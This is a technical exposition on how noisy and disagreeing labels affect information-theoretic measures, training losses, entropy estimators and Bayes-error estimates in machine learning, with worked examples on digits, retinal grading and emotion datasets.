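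The share of correct labels is a poor guide to how much information the labels carry. Suppose the labels are still right 20 per cent of the time, but annotators' mistakes always swap a given digit for the same wrong digit, and no two digits share the same wrong label. Each label then carries 1.80 nats, forty times as much as before. A label that is never right, but is picked at random from the nine wrong digits, still rules out one digit. It carries ln(10/9) = 0.105 nats, more than twice as much as the original labels. In both cases, ordinary training would produce a network that gives wrong answers, because it learns to predict the most common recorded label.

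Doctors' errors are rarely as random as the errors in the digit labels. Guan and colleagues used the digits to introduce their main project, a network that models each doctor who graded photographs of the retina. Two doctors agreed on a photograph's grade 55.4 per cent of the time, and a doctor who graded the same photograph twice gave it the same grade both times in 70.7 per cent of cases. The gap suggests lasting differences between doctors, which more labels from the same doctors would not average out.

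### Ranking classifiers with noisy labels

Mutual information can rank classifiers in the wrong order when only noisy labels are available. *L_DMI* (Xu, Cao and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two classifiers, in which annotators record class 1 correctly with probability 0.8 and class 2 with probability 0.6. The table shows the probability of each combination of output and label.

| | True class 1 | True class 2 | Recorded class 1 | Recorded class 2 |
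|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier, output 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| First classifier, output 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Second classifier, output 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Second classifier, output 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The top left entry for recorded labels, for instance, is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.24. Xu and colleagues compared mutual information with the determinant of each two-by-two block, ignoring its sign. The determinant is the product of the two entries on one diagonal minus the product of the other two.

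| Measure | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information with the true labels (nats) | 0.02416 | 0.02237 |
| Mutual information with the recorded labels (nats) | 0.00321 | 0.00323 |
| Determinant with the true labels | 0.050 | 0.040 |
| Determinant with the recorded labels | 0.020 | 0.016 |

The first classifier has 8 per cent more information about the true labels, but slightly less about the recorded ones. The example proves that mutual information can mislead, but the reversal is less than 1 per cent, so it doesn't show that this happens often.

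The block for recorded labels is the block for true labels multiplied by the noise matrix, which lists the probability of each recorded label for each true class. The determinant of a product is the product of the determinants, and the noise matrix here has determinant 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.4. Noise therefore multiplies every classifier's score by 0.4 and can't change their order. The training loss that Xu and colleagues propose is minus the logarithm of the determinant, so noise adds the same constant to every classifier's loss, and the best classifier on noisy labels is also the best on clean ones.

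The best classifier by this measure is not always the most accurate. If we swap the two outputs of both classifiers, the first is right 60 per cent of the time and the second 70 per cent. But always answering "class 2" would also be right 70 per cent of the time, and a constant answer has a determinant of zero. Xu and colleagues designed the loss for this situation. They trained networks on a set of pictures that was 10 per cent bags and 90 per cent clothes, and relabelled many of the bags as clothes. When most bags had the wrong label, a network trained with ordinary cross-entropy answered "clothes" every time, while one trained with the determinant loss still learned to tell bags from clothes.

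The proof needs two assumptions. The first is that the noise matrix has a non-zero determinant, so that the recorded labels still distinguish the classes. The digits with 80 per cent noise barely meet this condition, because their ten-by-ten noise matrix has a determinant of (1/9)⁹, or about 2.6 billionths. The theorem concerns exact probabilities, and a score that small would be hard to estimate from a finite sample.

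The second assumption is that once the true class is known, the noise does not depend on the input. The four scans violate this assumption if we take the majority diagnosis as the truth, because all the disagreement is about scans B and C. Consider a classifier that reports disease only for scan A and another that reports it only for scan B. Both have a determinant of 0.125 against the majority labels. Against individual votes, the first stays at 0.125 and the second drops to 0.075. If the second classifier also reported disease for scan A one time in ten, it would score higher than the first on majority labels (0.1375) but lower on votes (0.0875). So when some inputs are more ambiguous than others, the determinant can also reverse the order of two classifiers.

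The loss can still help when this assumption fails. Xu and colleagues used it to raise accuracy from 68.94 to 72.46 per cent on Clothing1M, a set of a million shopping photographs with labels taken from the sellers' text. The label errors probably depend on the photograph, so the theorem doesn't explain the gain.

In *Beyond Images*, Zhu, Wang and Liu (2022) asked how large a difference in mutual information must be before one can trust its direction. They studied two classes with noise that depends only on the class. When they measured information by total variation, which adds up absolute differences between probabilities instead of using logarithms, the noise never reversed the order as long as the two error rates added up to less than 1. For a classifier with two outputs, this measure is twice the determinant.

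For ordinary mutual information, Zhu and colleagues proved only that label noise preserves the order when the measured gap exceeds a threshold. If annotators flip 20 per cent of labels in both classes, the threshold is 0.322 bits. But such a label can carry at most 1 − h(0.2) = 0.278 bits about anything, so the guarantee never applies. At 10 per cent, the threshold is 0.269 bits and the maximum is 0.531. They also calculated lower thresholds for features that predict the class only weakly, which they consider the realistic case.

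### When the training loss can reach zero

How low a network's training loss can go depends on whether the noisy labels conflict. Suppose the training set has one doctor's reading for each of the four scans. A flexible network can give every recorded label a probability arbitrarily close to 1, so its loss can approach zero, even if the reading of scan B came from the lone dissenter.

Now suppose the training set contains all twenty votes. Scan B appears five times, four times as "disease" and once as "no disease", and the network has to give the same output each time. As before, the average cross-entropy is H(Y|X), which is 0.361 bits for this sample, plus the divergence between the vote shares and the network's outputs. The divergence is never negative, so the average loss can't fall below 0.361 bits, however large the network is. Giving the majority diagnosis a probability of 0.9 for every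 scan results in an average loss of 0.469 bits, and raising the probability to 0.99 increases the loss to 0.677 bits.

Label errors that are redrawn on every pass through the data act like conflicting labels. If Guan and colleagues had redrawn theirs at 80 per cent noise, the average loss could not have stayed below 2.26 nats, barely better than the 2.30 nats of a blind guess. Because they fixed the errors in advance, a large enough network could have reduced the loss to zero by memorising them. A few conflicting duplicates have little effect on this minimum. Those in ImageNet's training set raise it by less than 0.012 bits.

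### Label information in the weights

A network that correctly predicts a random label must have stored it somewhere. Achille and Soatto defined a measure of this storage in 2018, and Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights*, built a training method around it. Let W be the trained weights, which depend on the training data and the random starting point, and let Xⁿ and Yⁿ be the n training inputs and their labels. The label information in the weights is

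I(W; Yⁿ | Xⁿ) = H(Yⁿ | Xⁿ) − H(Yⁿ | Xⁿ, W)

This quantity measures how much the weights help someone reconstruct the training labels if they already have the inputs and know how labels depend on them. It is zero when the input determines the label, because they can then work out every label without the weights.

Achille and Soatto showed that the expected training loss, summed over the n examples, contains this term with a minus sign:

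expected loss = H(Yⁿ | Xⁿ) − I(W; Yⁿ | Xⁿ) + D

Here D is the remaining mismatch between the model's predictions and the labels' probabilities given the weights. Memorising noise therefore lowers a network's cross-entropy loss. When one scan has conflicting votes, this reduction is limited because the network can output only one distribution for that scan, and D adds back any reduction that would take the loss below the floor.

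Harutyunyan and colleagues used Fano's inequality to show that a network with little label information must make mistakes on its training set. If r is the expected share of training labels it gets wrong, then for K classes

h(r) + r log₂(K − 1) ≥ H(Y|X) − I(W; Yⁿ | Xⁿ)/n

For MNIST with 80 per cent noise, H(Y|X) is 3.26 bits. A network that stores nothing about the labels must fail to predict at least 80 per cent of them, which matches the share of labels that are incorrect. If it stores 1 bit per image, it must fail on at least 40.5 per cent. To fit every label, it needs 3.26 bits per image, about fifty times the 0.064 bits (0.044 nats) that each label carries about the digit.

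They also argued that storing less information in the weights should improve predictions on new data. A 2017 bound by Xu and Raginsky on the gap between training and test performance grows with the information about the training set in the weights, divided by the number of training examples, n. If a network memorises a fixed amount of noise per example, the bound stops improving as n grows.

LIMIT trains a classifier without using the labels directly in its updates. In ordinary training, the correction at the network's output is the predicted probabilities minus the recorded label, so the label directly affects the weight updates. LIMIT trains a second network to predict this correction from the image alone and updates the classifier with the prediction. The second network learns from the labels, so it could memorise them and pass them on to the classifier. To prevent this, the researchers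 penalise large predicted corrections, and they found the penalty essential.

In a demonstration where 80 per cent of the training labels were wrong, the classifier's training accuracy stayed near 20 per cent, the share of labels that were correct. Networks with the usual safeguards against overfitting soon exceeded 20 per cent, which they could only do by memorising wrong labels, and they classified new images poorly.

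| Test accuracy (%) | Cross-entropy | Determinant loss | Best LIMIT variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 50% wrong | 97.2 | 98.3 | 99.0 |
| MNIST, 80% wrong | 87.2 | 88.8 | 97.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% wrong | 81.0 | 85.0 | 90.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 80% wrong | 38.8 | 38.9 | 44.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% wrong | 44.9 | 46.1 | 60.8 |
| Clothing1M (real errors) | 68.9 | 71.2 | 71.4 |

The gains are large when the errors are artificial and evenly spread. With the real errors of Clothing1M, the difference between LIMIT and the determinant loss is smaller than the margin of error. Harutyunyan and colleagues attribute the determinant loss's weak result on CIFAR-100 to numerical problems with a 100-by-100 determinant. The LIMIT figures for CIFAR and Clothing1M also depend on starting the second network as a copy of the best cross-entropy model.

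The predicted corrections can also help find wrong labels. On MNIST, the researchers ranked images by the distance between the predicted correction and the correction the recorded label would have given. A wrongly labelled image ranked above a correctly labelled one 99.87 per cent of the time.

### Memorising noise without repeating it

These results suggest that memorising label noise harms a network, but the amount memorised can't fully explain the harm, because some learners fit every wrong label and still predict well. Harutyunyan (2023) acknowledges in *On Information Captured by Neural Networks* that memorising noisy labels barely affects test error in certain settings, though it does considerable damage in typical deep learning.

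Nikolaou (2026) proves in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* that all learners that fit every training label store the same amount of label noise. If a model reproduces every training label, anyone can recover the labels by feeding it the training inputs, so H(Yⁿ | Xⁿ, W) = 0. The stored information is then all of H(Yⁿ | Xⁿ), which is exactly n H(Y|X) bits when the examples are independent. Neither this amount nor bounds based on information in the weights can therefore distinguish good interpolating learners from bad ones.

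Nikolaou illustrates this with an artificial task. The input is a whole number from 0 to 7 together with 16 random bits unrelated to the label. The correct label records whether the number is at least 4, and noise flips it with probability 0.2 if the number is even and 0.1 if it is odd. The lowest possible error rate is therefore 0.15, and H(Y|X) is 0.595 bits. A learner that fits all 4,096 training examples stores about 2,437 bits of noise.

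Five quite different learners each reached a training error of 0.001, and conflicting labels explain why the error wasn't zero. The task has 2¹⁹ possible inputs, so among 4,096 random examples about 16 pairs should share an input, and about four of those pairs should have different labels. A learner that gives one answer per input must get at least one example in each of those four pairs wrong, and four errors in 4,096 is about 0.001. The theorem's exact equality requires a training set without conflicting labels, so a more general version applies here, which puts the storage between about 2,390 and 2,437 bits. The equality also doesn't apply to a dataset in which many inputs have several conflicting labels, because no such learner can fit it exactly.

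The five learners differ in how much their predictions on new inputs depend on the particular training set. Nikolaou calls this expressed information. The expressed information V(x) is the entropy of a learner's predictions for one new input x when it is trained many times, each time on a fresh sample. V(x) is 0 if the learner always gives the same answer, and 1 bit if it is equally likely to give either of two answers. The table shows V(x) averaged over new inputs. Excess error is the test error above the unavoidable 0.15.

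| Learner | How it predicts | Expressed information (bits) | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorise-and-smooth | looks up known inputs, otherwise takes a majority vote among examples with the same number | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Random forest | averages many decision trees | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| Gradient boosting | adds up small trees, each correcting the last | 0.406 | 0.064 |
| Nearest neighbour | copies the label of the most similar example | 0.642 | 0.125 |
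| Full-depth decision tree | splits the data until every label fits | 0.660 | 0.131 |

Nikolaou constructed a learner to show that it is possible to store every wrong label and almost never repeat one. It keeps the labels in a look-up table, but new inputs almost never match a stored one, so the wrong labels hardly ever affect a prediction. The nearest-neighbour rule stores just as many wrong labels but does repeat them, because each prediction copies one noisy label.

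For two classes, the link between expressed information and error is exact. Let π be the probability that a freshly trained model's prediction at x differs from the learner's usual one, so that V(x) = h(π). Let m be the difference between the two classes' true probabilities at x. The excess error at x is mπ if the usual prediction is the likelier class, and m(1 − π) if it is not. With unlimited data, each freshly trained nearest-neighbour model copies a fresh noisy label, so π is 0.2 for even numbers and 0.1 for odd numbers, while m is 0.6 and 0.8 respectively. The average excess error is (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1)/2 = 0.10, and V averages 0.595 bits, the same as H(Y|X). With 4,096 examples, both figures were somewhat higher.

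This exactness is easy to get, because V(x) is just another way of writing π, and a learner whose usual prediction is right can only lose accuracy by departing from it. The measure also counts every kind of dependence on the training set, including which inputs were sampled and the random seed. Nearest neighbour's 0.642 bits exceed the 0.595 bits of noise in a label, so some of them must come from something other than label noise.

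This is useful in practice because one can estimate V without labels for the new inputs. Nikolaou split each training set into two halves, trained a copy of each learner on each half, and chose the learner whose two copies disagreed least on unlabelled inputs. The halves must not overlap, because models trained on the same wrong label tend to agree on the same mistake. In five-fold cross-validation, for example, each wrong label is in the training data of four of the five models.

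Nikolaou tested this method on 225 combinations of real dataset, artificial noise and random seed, using it to choose among six learners designed to fit every label. The chosen learner's test error was on average 0.0055 higher than that of the best of the six. The average gap was 0.0136 when choosing by error on a held-out fifth of the noisy data, and 0.0056 with five-fold cross-validation, which took about four times as much computing.

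The method fails when some candidates are too simple for the task. A rigid model gives nearly the same wrong answers whatever data it is trained on, so its expressed information is very low. With 19 candidates that included such models, choosing the one with the least expressed information carried a penalty of 0.075, compared with 0.020 for five-fold cross-validation. The method also did slightly worse than five-fold cross-validation when the noise was biased towards one class, because every candidate then learns the same shifted boundary.

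### A score that rated every learner 0.99

In two earlier papers, Nikolaou proposed a different account, in which a good model is a "lossless maximal compression" of its input. The corresponding score is the mutual information between a model's predictions and the training labels, divided by the entropy of those labels. All five learners in the table score 0.99.

The cause is the consistent-label assumption, which holds almost exactly in this training set. When a model fits every label, the mutual information between its predictions and the labels equals the label entropy, so the score is 1 whether the labels are right or wrong. The few conflicting pairs lower the score to 0.99. Any information measure that uses only such a model's training predictions and labels has the same weakness.

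The ideal representation behind the score has a deeper problem. It is an output F, computed from the input without randomness, for which

I(F;X) = I(F;Y) = I(X;Y)

So F keeps everything the input reveals about the label and nothing else. Since F is a function of the input, I(F;X) = H(F), and the first equality requires H(F|Y) = 0. The noisy label alone must therefore determine F. With the four scans, only an F that carries no information meets this condition, for the same reason that no useful representation of them lies on the diagonal of the information plane. Nikolaou proves that for two classes such an F exists only if the labels have no noise or the input is useless for predicting them.

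The 2026 paper replaces this ideal with the simplest output that still permits the best decision. If only the number of correct answers matters, that output is the more likely class. For the four scans, this is the majority diagnosis, which has an entropy of 1 bit. If the predicted probabilities matter, the output is the label distribution, which has an entropy of 2 bits for the scans because all four vote shares differ. Both outputs exist whether or not the labels conflict.

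Nikolaou also reversed the old papers' claim that gradient boosting succeeds because it compresses its output during training. On the artificial task with noisy labels, the measure of compression again rose and then fell to 0.12. But over the same period, excess error rose from 0.011 after 15 rounds to 0.050 after 200, and expressed information rose from 0.09 to 0.35 bits. Test error fell during compression only on nearly noiseless data.

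### Where the noise shows up inside a network

A network's size also affects how much label noise reaches its predictions. As the number of adjustable parameters grows, test error often falls, rises to a peak where the network can just fit every training label, and then falls again. Researchers call this pattern double descent, and noisy labels make the peak higher. Nikolaou measured it in a simple model with 512 training examples and 20 per cent noise. Excess error was 0.034 with 64 parameters, 0.33 with 528 and 0.099 with 4,096. Expressed information also rose and then fell, from 0.26 bits to 0.98 and then to 0.57. At the peak, the predictions depended almost entirely on which sample the model was trained on.

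Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, looked for the same pattern in hidden layers. They replaced a share of the training labels with random ones, then trained networks in a wide range of sizes. They used one-hidden-layer networks for 4,000 MNIST images and four-stage convolutional networks for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They then compared the networks' responses to 2,000 test images.

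Information imbalance compares two representations of the same images, A and B, while avoiding the difficulties of estimating mutual information. For each image, it finds the most similar other image in A, then checks how that image ranks by similarity in B. The average rank, suitably scaled, is near 0 if A predicts which images are close together in B, and near 1 if the two are unrelated. If A predicts B better than B predicts A, then A is the more informative of the two.

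Hidden layers did show double descent. When two networks of the same size learned from the same noisy labels but started from different random weights, their hidden layers became less predictive of each other near the peak in test error, then more predictive again as the networks grew. In the largest networks, the imbalance between the two networks' hidden layers fell towards zero at every noise level.

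The researchers then compared networks trained on clean labels with networks trained on noisy ones. In small networks, moderate noise made the hidden layer slightly more informative, and on MNIST it also reduced the test error. Once a network had more parameters than training examples, the hidden layer was more informative if it was trained on clean labels. In the largest networks, the two were almost equivalent.

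The outputs just before the network converts them to probabilities still differed from one network to the next, and the differences grew with the noise. With clean labels, the hidden layer predicted these outputs almost perfectly, but with noisy labels it did not, even in very large networks. The memorised errors therefore seem to affect mainly how the last layer uses the hidden features. The experiments covered only two basic network designs on small images. Information imbalance also depends only on which images are closest together, so it could have missed other differences between the hidden layers.

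This robustness may also arise because training makes a wide layer little more informative, even when the labels are clean. A wide enough layer with random, untrained weights already provides features good enough for most tasks, and in large MNIST networks the layers trained on clean labels were about as informative as such random features. In the larger networks, however, training on purely random labels made the layer less informative than random features, and a new classifier built on it to recognise the correct digits was less accurate.

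## Estimating label uncertainty from a few labels per input

The conditional entropy H(Y|X) was easy to calculate for the four scans because the five doctors were the whole group. Researchers usually have only two to five labels per input, from a much larger group, and the obvious estimate of H(Y|X) from so few labels is too low. This makes the estimate of I(X;Y) too high, so the labels look more predictable than they are.

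### Why a few votes look too unanimous

H(Y) is easy to estimate because every label in the dataset helps, but H(Y|X) is hard to estimate because it depends on the label distribution of each input, and each input has only a few labels.

Suppose 80 per cent of a large group of doctors would see disease in a scan. The true entropy of a verdict is 0.722 bits, as for scan B. If three doctors read the scan, they all agree with probability 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52, and the plug-in estimate from their vote shares is 0. Otherwise they split two to one, and the estimate is h(1/3) = 0.918 bits. The expected estimate is

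0.52 × 0 + 0.48 × 0.918 = 0.44 bits

| Labels for the scan | Expected plug-in estimate (bits) | True entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.722 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.722 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.722 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.722 |

With 51 labels, about as many as each CIFAR-10H photograph has, the shortfall would be only about 0.014 bits.

The bias is always downward. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) gives a short proof. The observed vote shares are right on average, but entropy is a concave function of them, so chance variation in the votes lowers the average estimate. No formula can remove the bias completely, because with n labels for a two-class input, the expected value of any estimate is a polynomial of degree at most n in the true probability, and entropy is not a polynomial.

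As with one reading per scan, collecting more inputs doesn't correct the estimates. For a large collection of scans, with equal numbers like A, B, C and D and three readings of each, the plug-in estimate of H(Y|X) approaches 0.220 bits instead of 0.361, and the estimate of I(X;Y) approaches 0.780 bits instead of 0.639.

### Corrections and their assumptions

The Miller–Madow correction is the oldest one in common use. For K classes and n labels, the plug-in estimate is too low by about (K − 1)/(2n ln 2) bits, so the correction adds that amount. With two classes and three labels, it adds 0.240 bits. *The Harmonic Entropy Estimator* (2025) distinguishes a version that uses a known number of classes from one that counts only the classes observed in the sample.

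Both versions have problems when there are few labels. If K is known, the correction adds 0.240 bits even to a scan on which every doctor would agree. With seven classes and three labels, it adds 1.44 bits to every input. If K is the number of observed classes, a unanimous vote gets no correction, even when other doctors would have disagreed. Both versions estimate the entropy of a two-to-one split at 1.159 bits, more than the maximum of 1 bit for two classes. The formula is only the first term of an approximation, and *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (2014) explains that neither the plug-in estimate nor this correction is reliable unless there are many more labels than classes.

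Bayesian methods start from a prior, which assigns a plausibility to each label distribution before anyone votes, and update it with the votes. The usual choice is a Dirichlet prior, which acts like a few imaginary votes for each class. With two classes, a prior of one imaginary vote per class treats all label distributions as equally plausible. After three unanimous real votes, the average entropy under the updated prior is still 0.601 bits. *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator* (2008) warns that badly chosen imaginary votes can give worse estimates than no correction.

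Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek, in *Entropy and Inference, Revisited*, showed that with many classes, a Dirichlet prior with a fixed number of imaginary votes almost determines the entropy in advance. With 1,000 classes, entropy can be anything from 0 to about 10 bits, but its standard deviation under such a prior is never more than about 0.61 bits. Until there are many samples, the estimate therefore mostly reflects the prior, and its error bars are misleadingly narrow.

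Their solution, the NSB estimator, averages over priors with different numbers of imaginary votes, weighted so that every entropy from 0 to log₂ K is about equally likely before any labels are seen. It then reweights these priors by how well they fit the data, which depends mainly on how often the same class recurs. In tests with 1,000 classes and distributions typical of the prior, the error fell to about 10 per cent with only 30 samples.

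NSB assumes that the number of classes is known and that the distribution looks roughly like a draw from some Dirichlet prior. With only three votes between two classes, the estimate still depends heavily on the prior. NSB gives about 0.31 bits for a unanimous vote, which is too high if most inputs are clear-cut. It can also be too low, as Inoshita (2026) found in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* by simulating three labels drawn uniformly from seven classes, where the true entropy is 2.81 bits. On average, the plug-in estimate was 1.50 bits too low, the Miller–Madow estimate 1.12 bits and the NSB estimate 0.79 bits.

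Empirical Bayes uses the other inputs to set a shared prior for how common disagreement is. In the large collection of scans, 76 per cent of the three-reading votes are unanimous. A Dirichlet prior with 0.235 imaginary votes per class predicts that rate. The table compares the estimates, in bits.

| Estimator | Vote of 3–0 | Vote of 2–1 | Average for scans like B (true value 0.722) | Average for the collection (true value 0.361) |
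|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0 | 0.918 | 0.441 | 0.220 |
| Miller–Madow, observed classes | 0 | 1.159 | 0.556 | 0.278 |
| Miller–Madow, two known classes | 0.240 | 1.159 | 0.681 | 0.461 |
| One imaginary vote per class | 0.601 | 0.842 | 0.717 | 0.659 |
| NSB | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Shared prior | 0.241 | 0.763 | 0.492 | 0.366 |

Adding one imaginary vote per class gives the closest estimate for scans like B but the worst for the whole collection, because it adds so much uncertainty to the clear scans. The shared prior is almost exactly right for the collection, though it overestimates the entropy of clear scans and underestimates that of disputed ones. It is therefore better for estimating a dataset's H(Y|X) than for deciding which scans need a second look.

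A shared prior assumes that the inputs come from one population and that the chosen family of priors can describe it. Inoshita found that a single Dirichlet prior could not represent a mixture of near-unanimous and divided texts, and sometimes gave even higher estimates than NSB. He therefore combined several Dirichlet priors. The method also needs repeated labels, because you can't tell from one reading per input how often doctors would disagree.

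Applying a correction when nearly every input has one label can mislead, because the result may look trustworthy. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) shows this with neural networks that divide their inputs into regions. When there were more than 0.9 regions per sample, so that nearly every region held a single sample, the plug-in estimate of the information that regions give about labels was within 0.004 bits of H(Y) on average, whatever the network had learned. The Miller–Madow correction gave an impossible −2.46 bits. Three newer corrections gave plausible values, within 0.07 bits of H(Y), that were as uninformative as the plug-in estimate. Retraining the networks from different random starting points didn't reveal the problem, because the estimates varied least where the bias was greatest.

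### The lowest possible error rate

The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any predictor can reach on labels drawn from the true label distribution. If that distribution is known, the Bayes error follows directly. Predicting class y for input x is wrong with probability 1 − p(y|x), so the best prediction is the most probable class. Averaging over the inputs gives

Bayes error = Σ p(x) [1 − max p(y|x)]

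where the maximum is over the classes. For the four scans, this is (0 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0)/4 = 0.1. Fano's inequality also gives a lower limit on the error, from the entropy alone, but it is never tighter than this exact value.

With two classes, 1 − max p(y|x) is the smaller of the two probabilities. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) estimates its average directly by taking the smaller probability from each input's soft label and averaging over the inputs. This requires neither a trained model nor access to the inputs, so a hospital could use its doctors' stated confidence without releasing any scans. If the soft labels are exact, the estimate is correct on average, and with 10,000 inputs it is within 0.7 percentage points of the truth at least 95 per cent of the time.

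Vote shares from a few readings only approximate the soft labels, which biases the estimate. Three readings of a scan like B split two to one with probability 0.48. The smaller share is then 1/3 and is otherwise 0, so the expected estimate is 0.16, although the true value is 0.2. Ishida and colleagues can remove this bias if they also know which class most of the group would choose. They then average the share of votes for the other class, even when that class wins the sample. For scan B this gives 0.2 on average, even with one reading. But in practice people rarely know the group's majority unless they already know much of its label distribution.

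Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, proved that the estimate from vote shares is never too high on average and calculated tighter limits on how low it can be. For an input with probability q of the first class and m labels, the shortfall is at most

q(1 − q) / (m |2q − 1|)

For scan B with three readings, this limit is 0.089, while the actual shortfall is 0.04. The limit shrinks quickly as clear inputs get more labels. It is infinite for an even split, where a second limit, √(π/(2m)), applies instead. Inputs near an even split therefore need the most labels.

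For 10,000 images with 50 labels each, Ushio and colleagues calculate that the bias is at most 0.00276, provided the Bayes error is no more than 0.0005. The earlier limit they quote is 0.557, which is uninformative because the bias can't exceed 0.5. They took the 0.0005 from a test of a Vision Transformer, an image-recognition network, on a two-class version of CIFAR-10. But that test used the original CIFAR-10 labels, so it doesn't guarantee such a low Bayes error for the CIFAR-10H votes, which come from a different labelling process.

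Ishida and colleagues found that the Vision Transformer's error on the original labels was below the Bayes error they had estimated from CIFAR-10H, which should be impossible. They first suspected that the model had overfitted to the test images. Its error rose on a newly collected test set but remained below the estimate.

Ishida and colleagues settled on the explanation that the two sets of labels were based on different evidence. The makers of CIFAR-10 searched the internet for pictures of a named class, shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels and had people remove mislabelled ones. The CIFAR-10H annotators saw only the shrunken pictures and had to choose among ten classes, so they were less certain. When Ishida and colleagues scored the model on labels drawn from the CIFAR-10H votes instead, its error equalled or slightly exceeded the estimated limit.

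### Why calibration is not enough

One possible remedy is to calibrate the soft labels, so that among inputs with a soft label of 0.7, for example, 70 per cent of the recorded labels are positive. Ushio and colleagues show that even perfectly calibrated soft labels can give a badly wrong estimate of the Bayes error. Suppose two equally common classes never overlap, so the Bayes error is 0. A soft label of 0.5 for every input is perfectly calibrated, because half of the labels are positive, but it gives an estimated Bayes error of 0.5.

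If each of the four scans gets a soft label of 0.5, the labels are calibrated, but the estimated Bayes error is 0.5 instead of 0.1. If A and B get 0.9 and C and D get 0.1, the labels are also calibrated, and the estimate is exactly 0.1. Pooling scans raises the estimate only when their majority diagnoses differ, because opposing votes then cancel out. Perfectly calibrated soft labels can therefore make the estimated Bayes error too high but never too low.

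Ushio and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the soft labels rank the inputs correctly, even if their values are wrong. Their method, isotonic calibration, also needs one hard label per input from the distribution of interest. It sorts the inputs by soft label and finds the non-decreasing sequence of probabilities that best fits the hard labels. For example, if the hard labels of four sorted inputs are 0, 1, 0 and 1, the middle two are out of order and both get 0.5. If the ranking is correct, the estimate approaches the true Bayes error as the number of inputs grows. Random errors in the ranking can leave a bias that more inputs don't remove.

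On the two-class CIFAR-10 task, they corrected the CIFAR-10H soft labels with the original labels, and the estimated Bayes error became much more plausible. The true value is unknown, so they also added known amounts of label noise to six real datasets and checked whether each method's estimate rose as it should. Of the ten methods, isotonic calibration ranked in the top three on five datasets, and Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, did so on all six. Platt scaling lacks the same theoretical guarantee, however, and the theory covers only two classes.

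An application to peer review shows why the ranking assumption is hard to check. Ishida and colleagues used reviewers' average scores and the final decisions to estimate the Bayes error of acceptance at ICLR, a machine learning conference, and got values between 6.8 and 9.6 per cent for 2017 to 2023. Because the data contain only scores and decisions, the estimate measures how well scores predict decisions, and someone who had read the papers might predict the decisions better. Ushio and colleagues interpret the Bayes error as the chance that an ideal reviewer rejects a good paper or accepts a bad one, but the estimate doesn't establish whether the decisions were right.

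### How much of an emotion classifier's error is unavoidable

Inoshita tested how much the choice of estimator matters in practice, using GoEmotions, a collection of 57,828 texts that annotators labelled with 27 emotions or "neutral". Each text has 3.41 annotators on average. He grouped the labels into seven broad classes, and into four for a second analysis, and measured a public classifier's error against the label of a randomly chosen annotator. He then estimated the share of this error that no classifier could avoid:

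irreducible share = estimated Bayes error / classifier's error

Inoshita divided each text's annotators into two groups to avoid using the same votes for both parts of this fraction. Inoshita estimated the limit from the first group's labels and scored the classifier against the second group's. If the number of annotators was odd, the extra one went to the first group, so a text with three annotators had two for the limit and one for scoring.

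Scan B shows why this separation is needed. The majority of three readings disagrees with those same readings 16 per cent of the time on average. It disagrees with a new doctor's reading 26 per cent of the time, because the majority of three is sometimes the minority view in the whole group. The true limit, which is the disagreement rate of the best possible predictor, is 20 per cent. If the same readings set both the limit and the score, a predictor fitted to those readings can appear to beat the best possible one.

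The noise model is meant to separate annotators' random errors from real differences of opinion. It assumes that annotator a draws a label from the text's own distribution with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise from a noise distribution that is the same for every text. The noise distribution is either uniform over the classes or matches the class frequencies. Each annotator has a separate ε, which can be estimated because annotators label many texts and each text has several annotators. Inoshita left out a confusion matrix because real ambiguity between similar emotions could then be counted as error.

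With seven classes, the classifier's error was 0.388. The irreducible share depended almost entirely on how he estimated the limit:

| Estimate of the limit | Irreducible share of the classifier's error |
|---|---|
| Plug-in, after removing noise | 0.38 |
| Plug-in | about 0.52 |
| Shared prior or NSB, with or without removing noise | 0.90 to 1.03 |

So the same classifier has either a lot of room for improvement or almost none. A share above 1 would mean it does better than the best possible predictor. Inoshita treats such a value as a warning that the limit is too high, that test labels have leaked into training, or that the limit and the score measure different things.

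He accepted a claim only if it held at the cautious end of all the estimates and confidence intervals, for both seven and four classes. The only claim that passed was that at least about 33 per cent of the classifier's error is irreducible. The lowest value of this share, across several settings of the noise model and several random divisions of the annotators, was 0.3375.

This is probably far below the true share. The plug-in estimate is biased downwards, and the group that sets the limit has only about 2.3 labels per text. The noise model also removes too much. In a simulation with similar numbers of annotators, it estimated the average error rate at 0.375 when the true rate was 0.212, and the limit after noise removal was 0.216 when the true value was 0.373. Inoshita also removes annotators' random slips from the limit but not from the classifier's error, which lowers the share further.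 A classifier can't predict these slips any better than real differences of opinion, so both cause unavoidable error when it is scored on raw labels.

In another simulation, Inoshita generated 100 datasets with a true limit of 0.261 and three labels per text. On average, the plug-in estimate was too low by 0.072, NSB was too high by 0.064, and the shared prior was off by 0.001. But the shared prior's 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only 75 per cent of the time. The artificial data also came from the family of distributions that the shared prior assumes, so this was an easy test for it. The range from the plug-in estimate to NSB contained the true value every time, so it is the safer result to report.

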